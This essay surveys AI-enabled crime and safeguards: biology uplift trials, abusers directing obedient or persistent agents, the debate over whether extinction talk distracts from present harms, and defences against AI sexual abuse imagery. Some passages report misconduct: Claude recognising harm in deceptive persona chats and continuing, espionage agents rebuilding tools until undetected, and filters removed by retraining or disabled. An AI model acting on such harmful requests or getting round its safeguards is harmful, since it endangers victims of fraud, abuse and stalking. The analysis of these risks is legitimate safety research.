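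AI helps much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that people had not yet learned to use them well.

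The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, also supports this. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked non-experts to write a plan for a laboratory procedure with viruses. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one. Odds are not the same as probability, so if 10 percent of people succeeded without AI, about 34 percent would have succeeded with it.

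The usual explanation for the gap between written and practical work is "tacit knowledge", skill that people gain from practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because they could watch techniques that a chatbot can only describe.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this barrier is lower than it sounds. They say that people can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks, while expert judgement takes years, and they think the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills. Hong's results support them on one point, since more than half of the people without AI learned to keep cells alive, which experts had expected to be difficult. But only about one participant in 17 completed the core tasks in eight weeks,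 so learning separate skills is much easier than completing the whole process.

Bad advice from the AI may explain some of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. Of the 60 people with AI who got as far as requesting materials, 31 went on to use a combination or method that could not have worked. Of the other 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. That figure may overstate how often novices would succeed with a correct plan, since those who planned correctly may also have been the most careful workers. But the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect.

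Other recent evidence is thinner:

- *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed, but reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus.
- Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents could begin to use specialist biology software, which normally takes expertise, but not reliably. Closed models often refused when the work looked risky.
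- Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by an AI developer in November, describes a trial of whether its new model helped novices plan to reconstruct a dangerous virus more than a rival model did. Reflection concluded that neither gave material help. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result, so this is much too confident.

AI might help trained scientists as well as novices, and trials with undergraduates cannot measure how much it adds to a trained scientist's abilities. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported weapons development. In the commentary *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) counts five such cases. Such research may have an innocent purpose, and the cases do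 not show that anyone was building a weapon.

Hong and colleagues removed several practical obstacles by supplying an equipped laboratory and the materials, and by splitting the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would need to obtain everything without alarming a supplier, join the steps together, and work in secret for months with nobody to spot mistakes. The attacker would then have to produce enough of the pathogen and spread it. AI can advise on some of this, but it does not supply a laboratory or hide the work from neighbours.

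These obstacles are a reason to doubt the lower rows of the table, but they do not justify much confidence about the next few years, because the best trial tested models that are now well over a year old. After seeing its results, Parry's forecasters predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI has improved on written tests faster than most forecasters expected, so these predictions could be too low.

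### An AI that obeys an abuser

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that better alignment can help people with bad aims, and this applies to abusers too. If solving misalignment means only making an AI do what its user wants, an abuser would get more reliable help from it.

The online essay *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that long before anyone builds a superhuman AI, many people will have a very capable one, and somebody will tell it to plan a revenge attack on an ex. It adds that an AI that refuses a cunning user's harmful commands would almost certainly also avoid harm that its user did not intend.

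A reader replied that preventing misuse and preventing misalignment are separate tasks. This is right, because blocking requests for revenge does not stop a system from causing harm that nobody requested. Another reader pointed out that misuse of weaker systems would make loss of control irrelevant only if that misuse were itself an existential danger. A revenge attack on one woman is terrible, but it is not an existential danger.

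Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* makes the same distinction for much larger harms. An AI that faithfully follows its operators could help them fight a war of extinction or keep a dictatorship in power permanently. Martin considers war the biggest of these threats, but says the ratings behind this judgement rest on intuition.

A little arithmetic shows why an AI that cares about other people must sometimes refuse its user. Suppose it scores each possible action as

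benefit to the user − (w × harm to others)

where w is the weight it gives to everyone else. A man asks where his former partner now lives. Finding her is worth 5 to him on some scale and would do her 20 units of harm. A purely obedient AI has a w of zero, so it scores the action at 5 and finds her. With a w of 1, the score is 5 − 20 = −15, and it refuses. A smaller w only raises the amount of harm it takes to produce a refusal. An AI that would never refuse, whatever the harm, must therefore give other people no weight at all.

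The harder problem is that the AI seldom knows who is asking. A lawyer who has to deliver court papers might make the same request. Suppose an honest user gains 10 from the answer and an abuser would use it to do 100 units of harm. If p is the chance that the user is an abuser, the AI should refuse when

100p > 10 × (1 − p)

which is true when p is above one in 11, or about 9 percent. At that level it turns away ten honest people for every abuser. That is a real cost, and an abuser can reduce the chance of refusal by lying.

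An AI with regard for others might go beyond refusing and warn the woman or call the police. This is riskier, because a mistaken call to the police can harm an innocent person much more than a mistaken refusal. An AI that acts against its user on its own judgement is also closer to what people who worry about misalignment fear. It seems wiser to let AI refuse fairly readily and let people decide whether to intervene, even though OpenAI's reviewers decided wrongly about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

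### Persistent agents in the hands of abusers

A persistent agent is an AI system that works towards a goal for days or weeks, remembers what it has done, and uses accounts and software without needing new instructions. As Ngo argued, once a person tells such an agent to do harm, it may behave much like an agent that chose to do harm on its own.

Some of the necessary abilities already exist. The dating studio's personas showed that AI can keep up thousands of deceptive conversations. Anthropic also describes an espionage group that it links to the Russian state. The group's AI agents checked whether security software had detected its hacking tools and, if so, rebuilt them until they went undetected. The group also read officials' private messages and gained access to people's live camera streams. A stalker would want the same kind of access, but has not had an intelligence service's help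 to get it.

The middle column of this table contains forecasts, not reports of known cases.

| Crime | Forecast | What might limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming | An offender's agent befriends hundreds of children at once and remembers what each one confides | A platform can notice hundreds of similar conversations more easily than a few |
| Stalking | An agent follows every public trace of one person and finds her again after she moves or changes her accounts | An AI company can refuse or close the account, but not if the agent runs on an open-weight model |
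| Coercion | An agent sends threats day and night, to the victim and to her friends and employer | Police may know who is responsible from the victim's history with him |

The forecasts all assume that time and attention now limit what abusers do. Suppose a groomer can keep up ten conversations at once and harms one in every 100 children he talks to. He would harm about one child in every ten rounds of conversations. An AI agent that kept up 1,000 conversations equally well would harm ten children in a single round. But the agent might be less persuasive than he is, and the platform might catch it early.

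A stalker has only one target, so he gains something different. He has to sleep and go to work, and he may eventually lose interest. An agent would continue regardless, and the victim would lose the relief she gets when he is busy.

The grooming forecast is the best supported, because it extends what AI already does to adults on dating apps. It is much less certain how well an agent could track a person who is trying to hide. Refusals may also help less than they should, because in some of the studio's conversations Claude recognised the harm and continued anyway.

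### When defenders have the same AI

One reply to these forecasts is that victims, police and platforms will have AI too. An AI assistant could screen out threats and save them as evidence, so the victim doesn't have to read them. Police could search a seized computer in hours, and platforms could look for patterns of grooming instead of particular words.

Defenders may also get the best AI first. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders can see a dangerous ability coming and when criminals can easily use it. Strong safeguards on the most capable models lengthen it. But the institute put the gap between closed and open models at only four to eight months, and a school or police force can take longer than that to buy software. In the espionage case, Anthropic thinks the advantage may have passed to the attackers, who could in theory rebuild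 their tools faster than defenders learned to detect them.

The same AI may protect people better from fraud than from image abuse, because a fraudster has to get past every check. The message must reach the victim, the victim must believe it, the bank must approve the payment, and the money must be gone before anybody recalls it. Suppose each of these four checks stops only half of all attempts. The share that succeeds is

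0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06, or 6 percent

With a fabricated nude picture, defenders have to stop every copy. Suppose 20 pupils try to pass the picture on, and a platform blocks each attempt with 90 percent reliability. The chance that it blocks them all is

0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12, or 12 percent

So four mediocre checks stop 94 percent of the frauds, while a much better filter fails to contain the picture in seven cases out of eight. In practice, checks are less independent than this calculation assumes. A cloned voice might fool both the victim and the bank, and a platform that has identified a picture once may block every later copy, though it cannot block copies that pupils show each other on their phones.

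Fraud depends on the victim doing something, such as sending money, so her AI assistant has a chance to warn her first, and a bank can sometimes return the money. A girl can appear in a fabricated picture without having done anything, so her assistant may not detect it until it is already going round her school. Fraud losses reported to the FBI are still rising, though, so banks and their customers are not yet making full use of their chances to prevent fraud or recover the money.

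Someone preparing a biological attack, like someone committing fraud, has to succeed at every step, and defenders can interrupt any of them. Once the pathogen is released, defenders have to contain every chain of infection, much as they have to find every copy of an abusive image once it spreads. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of Covid infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its discovery. AI might speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute the vaccine, so the best chance to stop such an attack is before the pathogen is released.

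For that purpose, Bostrom suggests background checks on staff in some laboratories and letting only a few closely monitored companies make DNA. He thinks protecting against every kind of black ball would take far more, including real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. Martin warns that surveillance governments introduce for good reasons can spread to other uses and end in totalitarian rule. Any operator of a worldwide surveillance system could also use it to follow a former partner.

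## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present crimes

Many critics of the focus on existential risk say that talk of extinction takes attention away from the harm AI does now. Researchers can test this claim, called the distraction hypothesis, by tracking where attention, money and staff go. That evidence would not show whether a shift was a mistake, because someone who thinks extinction is the greater danger would welcome it.

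### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues pieced the argument together from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts, because academics had seldom set it out carefully. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI research. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Uuk's employer therefore has a stake in the answer, though readers can check the reasoning themselves.

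The first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today.

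Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but powerful industries usually are, and tobacco and energy companies used their influence to downplay risks. On the third effect, Google's chief executive called biased pictures from one of the company's image generators "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline, which suggests that companies care about present harms that damage their brands. On the fourth, they note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

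They also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger does not always reduce attention to another. But they accept there could be "some" distraction. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data may help people now but do little to prevent extinction, so a developer with limited time might have to choose.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is largely unsupported, though it could still be true. Several of their counterexamples are single cases, such as one governor's decisions in one year. The four effects they consider also leave out the simplest way distraction could happen, since a foundation has a fixed budget and a graduate student can choose only one career.

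Some people who warn of extinction dismiss other harms. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, as saying in 2023 that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Critics are right to object to remarks like this, but the remarks are not evidence that money or staff moved away from work on other harms as a result.

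### What headlines do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe the most direct test of the hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recorded their hypotheses and methods for all three in advance (preregistration), which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

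In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening lines about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

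The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

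| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
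| Impact if they happen | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the first result, a rise in concern, is clearly more than chance. The second experiment found the only fall, which very nearly reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. If that fall was real, stories about extinction made present harms seem less serious. But the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of just one, found no such fall. Its results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4.

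The flat claim in the article's title and introduction is therefore slightly too strong. Hoes and Gilardi are more careful in their results, where they write that they did not find consistent evidence of distraction. A large drop in concern is unlikely, but a small one remains possible. People also started out more worried about the present. Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms.

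Hoes and Gilardi mention deepfake pornography as an immediate harm, but they report results for immediate harms as a group, which also includes bias, misinformation and job losses. So their results do not show how headlines about extinction affect concern about sexual abuse or fraud in particular.

A more serious limitation is that participants can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but governments have to divide limited money and time between them. A minister could be as worried about abuse as ever and still give the only free slot in the legislative timetable to a bill on advanced AI. Participants also read a few headlines once, whereas officials, funders and students choosing a career may have heard warnings about extinction for years.

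Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay on unreliable extinction estimates, responded to the experiments by saying he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He pointed out that the experiments concern individual opinion and that distraction could also happen among the coalitions that influence policy, though he thought it had not happened there either.

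### Which messages move the public

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI are most compelling to people. They work for campaign and advocacy organisations and want the public to demand stronger rules on AI, partly to prevent a catastrophe.

In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person therefore saw each message about three times:

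(15 × 4) ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3

Unlike the ratings in the headline experiments, this method forces people to choose. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The test measured which messages people prefer, not whether they sign a petition or write to a politician. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter. When they talked about children, they repeatedly mentioned two young people whose suicides had become news stories about chatbots. Concern for children might extend to sexual abuse imagery, but the test did not establish that.

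If people find extinction the least compelling warning, it is unlikely to distract them from other dangers. But public opinion may not matter most. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when voters do not rank an issue highly, officials and organised interests largely decide what happens. Their survey in five countries found that people ranked AI low among important problems. Distraction is therefore more likely inside governments, companies and foundations than among voters.

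### News coverage and political agendas

In the news, extinction gets a little less coverage than the category that includes sexual abuse. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent of the articles, and "content safety", which includes child abuse material and non-consensual sexual images, appeared in 8.29 percent. Societal risks, mainly economic harm and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6 percent. If coverage of other AI risks is displacing coverage of sexual abuse, these societal risks are more likely to be responsible than extinction.

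These figures are rough because a language model sorted the articles and made many mistakes, and because the content safety category also includes instructions for making weapons. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that malicious use was the second most common type of AI risk in news stories and the third most common in academic papers. Neither study shows whether coverage of abuse fell when coverage of extinction rose.

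Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) make the strongest complaint about governments in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. They argue that the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process gave priority to catastrophic and existential risks, and that this drew attention away from pressing social problems. They describe a "visibility gap" between the harm AI does and the speculative risks that governments discuss.

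They are at least partly right about the summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk. But their evidence is a review of 167 research papers on the harms of AI, which cannot show what the governments would otherwise have discussed. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out some harms, but not of leaving out sexual abuse imagery, since the developer, the offender and the victim may live in different countries.

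For wider evidence, Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 review by Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. After prominent scientists and executives warned of extinction that spring, Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew. President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn dealt with bias, fraud and disinformation as well as larger dangers. This is evidence against a sudden collapse of interest in present harms, but weaker evidence against a gradual shift, because the review covered only a few months and ChatGPT was raising interest in nearly everything about AI.

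### What researchers study

Research attention is easier to measure than political attention. Silva used AI models to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total. Papers on AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, stayed between 5 and 7 percent each year. Their number rose from 318 to 1,213 as the conferences grew.

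Silva argues that the growth of AI safety has shifted political attention away from harms that people suffer now, but the study did not measure political attention. It counted papers, and found that the number of safety papers grew very fast while the number of ethics papers did not fall. The count cannot rule out that ethics would have grown faster if safety had attracted fewer researchers.

Most of the new safety papers were not directly about catastrophe either. Nearly three-quarters concerned how models work inside, how to attack them to find weaknesses, or how to train them to behave well. Only 28 of 2,182, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about deception by AI, biological risk, tests for dangerous abilities, or controlling AI systems that might resist control. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) also found that safety research covers much more than existential risk. Concern about extinction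 may still have motivated some of the other papers, and much safety research appears in company reports and blog posts instead of at conferences.

Critics have a better argument in another of Silva's findings, that only 11 percent of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their summaries, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. But none of Silva's 20 categories of ethics research is specifically about sexual abuse or fraud, and Silva's definition of safety includes deliberate misuse. A researcher who moved from ethics to safety might therefore end up working more on crime.

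The two fields have little to do with each other:

- Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed who had written papers together, using 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors of the same type. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields.
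- Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers and found that 95.4 percent did not seriously engage with the other field. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to reject the other side's whole approach, but fewer than 2 percent of either did so.

The division may be less sharp than the first of these figures suggests. By Roytburg and Miller's keyword-based measure, just over half of researchers with at least two papers had touched on both subjects.

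The two fields waste effort when they study the same problem separately, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list malicious use among the topics the fields share. But this separation is not evidence that one field draws attention away from the other, because two groups that rarely talk to each other could both be growing or could be competing for the same students and grants.

### Money and staff

None of these studies counts money or staff. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that funding may be a main cause of hostility between the fields, but they leave that question to other researchers.

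The few published grant figures give no sign that funders abandoned work on present harms after the warnings of 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. That November, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million addressing AI's present harms. These grants may reflect decisions made before the warnings, and they mostly concern bias, workers' rights and democracy, not child protection.

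Critics and their opponents can also draw opposite conclusions from the same budget, because

spending on present crimes = total budget × share for present crimes

Suppose a ministry spends £10 million a year on the dangers of AI, £8 million of it on present crimes. Warnings about extinction then persuade the government to double the budget, and the share for present crimes falls from 80 to 50 percent. Spending on those crimes still rises to £10 million, though a critic could point to the sharp drop in their share. If the budget had grown only to £12 million, the same 50 percent share would have cut spending on present crimes to £6 million, and victims would have lost out.

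Staffing figures for companies are even harder to find. The best-known is for Grok, whose safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Distraction doesn't seem to explain this shortage, because xAI seems to have neglected catastrophic risks too. Axios reports that the company received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which is based largely on companies' preparations for such risks, though the institute's reviewers share its concerns and may grade harshly.

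### Complements and substitutes

The distraction hypothesis treats worries about AI as what economists call substitutes. People who buy more butter want less margarine, and according to the hypothesis, people who worry more about extinction worry less about present crimes. If the two worries were complements, like printers and ink, more of one would lead to more of the other.

The opposing argument is that concern about extinction and concern about present crimes usually reinforce each other. Someone who learns that AI is dangerous in one way tends to believe more easily that it is dangerous in another, and the rise in concern in the first headline experiment fits this. Swoboda and colleagues add that warnings about extinction strengthen the case for regulating AI now. However, a politician who regards extinction as science fiction may also come to distrust every other warning about AI.

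The argument that the two concerns do not compete is fairly convincing when applied to people's worries, but less so when applied to their work. An engineer who is testing whether a model helps with biological weapons cannot use the same afternoon to test whether it makes nude images of real people. A company with more money can hire a second engineer, so the conflict is worst when staff numbers are fixed and a deadline is close. Grants and parliamentary time are also limited in any one year, but public concern can increase them later.

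Attention to present harms could also distract from extinction, as some people who fear extinction complain. Trippenbach and colleagues instead suggest campaigning on present harms to jobs and children to create demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. Such a campaign could help victims of abuse, but only if the resulting rules also cover abuse.

### Data that would settle the question

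Governments, police forces, foundations and AI companies could publish each year how much money and how many staff they assign to each danger. Even then, a rise in work on abuse would not disprove that talk of extinction distracts from it, because the work might have grown faster without that talk. A better method is to compare work on abuse at similar organisations, only some of which take on work about extinction.

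Suppose two regulators each have 40 people working on child safety. One of them receives a new duty to monitor catastrophic risk. Two years later it has 44 people on child safety, while the other has 50. The estimated effect of the new duty is

(44 − 40) − (50 − 40) = −6

The first regulator's child safety team grew, but the comparison suggests it has six fewer people than it would have had without the new duty. If the second regulator's team had reached only 41 people, the same calculation would give +3, suggesting that the two kinds of work are complements. The comparison is fair only if both teams would have grown at the same rate without the new duty, so researchers would need data from many regulators, including several years of figures from before the duty began.

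Researchers could study the effect on careers by asking people who enter AI safety what work they would have done instead. If many would have worked on child protection, that would support the critics, but victims of abuse have lost little if most would have designed advertising software.

Repeating the headline experiment with civil servants, grant-makers and company managers would be quicker. They would divide a fixed sum between sexual abuse, fraud and existential risk instead of rating each one.

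## Safeguards in models and on the sites that distribute them

Money spent on preventing AI crimes by individuals takes less from work on existential risk, and vice versa, if the same safeguards work against both. Companies can apply safeguards at many points, from choosing a model's training data to removing a nudification app from a store. Researchers have tested several of these safeguards against sexual abuse imagery. Some seem to reduce the abuse, but none reliably stops a determined offender who runs an open-weight model.

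### Filtering the training data

Developers can leave sexual material out of an image model's training data. Removing CSAM alone is not enough, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two. Child protection groups therefore advise developers to remove pictures of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations.

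Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how well this works. They first compared more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 94 percent of them, but it also wrongly flagged 35 percent of the pictures without a child. If 7 percent of a collection of two billion pictures showed children, the number left after filtering would be

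2,000,000,000 × 0.07 × 0.06 = 8.4 million

They then trained image models from scratch, with and without the filter. Because trying to generate CSAM would have been illegal, they instead counted how many attempts it took to get a picture of a child wearing glasses. Filtering made this harder, but someone who made 12 attempts would still very likely succeed. The children drawn by the filtered models also looked at least six years older than those drawn by the unfiltered ones. Further training removed most of this protection, and could do so even when the filter had missed nothing. Filtering also made the models worse at drawing playgrounds and young women.

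The extra attempts matter more on a hosted service than on a private computer. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt has a 25 percent chance of succeeding, an offender needs 11 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If a filter cuts the chance per attempt to 5 percent, the offender needs 59. A company that checks requests then has 59 opportunities to notice the offender instead of 11, but someone running the model at home only has to wait a few minutes longer.

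Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives closed models limited protection and open models none. That is true for offenders who are willing to retrain a model, but many people are not. Kamachee and colleagues point to the history of Stability AI's open image models. The first was trained on data that included pornography. The company filtered adult content out of the data for the second, then apparently put it back for a successor in 2023. The table shows how many adapted versions of each model were available on Civitai, a site where people share image and video models. The last column is calculated from the other two.

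| Stability AI model | Versions tagged as sexual | Ratio of sexual to other versions | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, August 2022 | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 76,000 |
| Second, November 2022 (filtered) | 186 | 0.20 | About 900 |
| Successor, July 2023 | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 28,000 |

The second model had 99.5 percent fewer sexual versions than the first, but it also had nearly 99 percent fewer non-sexual versions, because most people did not use it. The ratio of sexual to non-sexual versions, which allows for this, fell by more than half, so filtering probably did reduce sexual use, though by far less than the raw counts suggest. Users who disliked the filtered model could also keep using the first one, which Stability AI had no way to recall.

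### Training a model to refuse

After a model has learned from its data, the developer can train it to refuse certain requests or to "unlearn" how to make sexual images. This is much cheaper than starting again with filtered data, but it tends to suppress an ability without removing it. According to Kamachee and colleagues, most unlearning methods for image models are brittle. One method from 2025, however, withstood up to 2,500 steps (small adjustments of the model's weights) of retraining on sexual images.

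Some models have seemed safe only because they were not very capable. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, gave seven open models 1,184 requests for sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe images, with all external filters switched off. On one set of requests, two diffusion models produced unsafe images 20 and 28 percent of the time. Five models of a newer type, which combine image generation with the language skills of a chatbot, did so 30 to 61 percent of the time. The diffusion models often misread complicated requests and produced garbled pictures, and these pictures counted as safe.

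This kind of protection disappears as models improve, and METR's reassurance about Anthropic's models depended on it too.

### Checking requests and images

Companies that run hosted services can check both requests and finished images, but many do not. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine et al., 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put a face on a nude image. Seventy percent complied. The other 30 percent had some kind of safeguard, so refusing was evidently feasible.

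A filter would have been feasible for Grok as well. *BODYBENCH* (2026) cites independent audits which found that over half of users' requests to edit images of people were attempts to undress them. When abuse is this common, a filter can rightly block many more requests than it wrongly blocks. Suppose it stops 90 percent of abusive requests and 5 percent of the others. If half of 200 requests were abusive, it would block 90 abusive requests and five innocent ones. Finding a would-be killer among millions of chatbot users is much harder, because nearly all of them are innocent.

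Safety checks on a downloaded model run on the user's own computer, where the user can switch them off, and many models come without any. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) covers image models whose makers advertised them for purposes that model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict. Only 45 of the 1,141 complete models included the most widely available safety filter, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it.

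People could in theory protect photographs of themselves before posting them by adding noise too faint to see, which is meant to make later edits fail. *BODYBENCH* notes that earlier research had not tested this method against nudification. Even if it works, it cannot protect pictures that are already online or that somebody else posts.

Some developers also build in a watermark, a hidden signal showing which model made an image. This can help police work out whether a suspect created an image or only downloaded it, though it cannot prevent abuse. Mai and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether watermarks survive fine-tuning.

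### Hash matching, bans and reports

Hash matching can stop an image from spreading once somebody has identified it as abusive. The software reduces each picture to a short string of ones and zeros, called a hash, so that similar pictures get similar hashes. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) explains that, in the ideal case, two randomly chosen pictures have the same k-digit hash with probability 2<sup>−k</sup>. For a 64-digit hash, that is about one in 18 billion billion.

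Companies also want to catch resized or edited copies, so they accept hashes that nearly match. If the software allows up to ten of the 64 digits to differ, the chance that two unrelated pictures match rises to about one in 100 million. Roughly one innocent picture in 100 would then match an image in a database of a million known images. Real hashes are not perfectly random, so the true rate could differ, but the calculation shows how a loose threshold like Amazon's can produce many false alarms. A strict threshold would miss more altered copies.

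Hash matching misses newly generated images and, according to Mai and colleagues, has no equivalent for models. A social network can use hashes to find copies of an abusive picture of a woman, but a model-sharing site has no comparable way to find a model that makes such pictures of her.

Hosted services can also ban offenders, report CSAM to NCMEC and, in some cases, alert the police. A ban achieves little if the person can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. Fear of being identified put some dark-web users off Grok, but it does not deter everyone. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) studied 282,154 comments on an anonymous forum and 78,308 Reddit submissions from the second half of 2025, and found that many users knew about the laws on fabricated intimate images but were not worried about them.

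The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off someone who misuses it by closing an account, because users run their own copies. Some developers ask for contact details before a download, so they know who took a copy but not what that person does with it.

### Open and closed releases

OpenAI and Stability AI released similarly powerful image models in 2022 but protected them very differently. OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the finished images, required users to register, and suspended suspicious accounts. Stability AI relied on a licence, a user agreement, a trial period and a filter that users could remove. According to Kamachee and colleagues, researchers later got some sexual images out of DALL-E 2, but adapted versions of Stability AI's model became the main tools for making fabricated intimate images.

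This comparison cannot show that open weights alone caused the difference, because the two companies also used different data and checks. Two other releases help separate these causes.

| | Sexual content filtered from training data | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | DALL-E 2: no known large-scale abuse | Grok: perhaps 3 million sexualised images in 11 days |
| Open weights | Stability AI's second model: little sexual use, and little use of any kind | Stability AI's first model: the main tool for fabricated intimate images |

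Keeping a model closed therefore does not protect people if the company neglects its other safeguards. But the owner of a closed model can still restrict it after release, as X did within weeks with Grok's image editing. Stability AI could not do this with the models it had released openly.

In late 2025 Kamachee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in video. They took ten popular families of open-weight video models and counted how often each appeared in searches of Reddit, Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models. One family accounted for 40 percent of the results on sexual Reddit forums, 62 percent of the sexual models on Civitai and the archive, and 94 percent of the sexual videos on Civitai. A second family made up another 46 percent of the results on the sexual Reddit forums.

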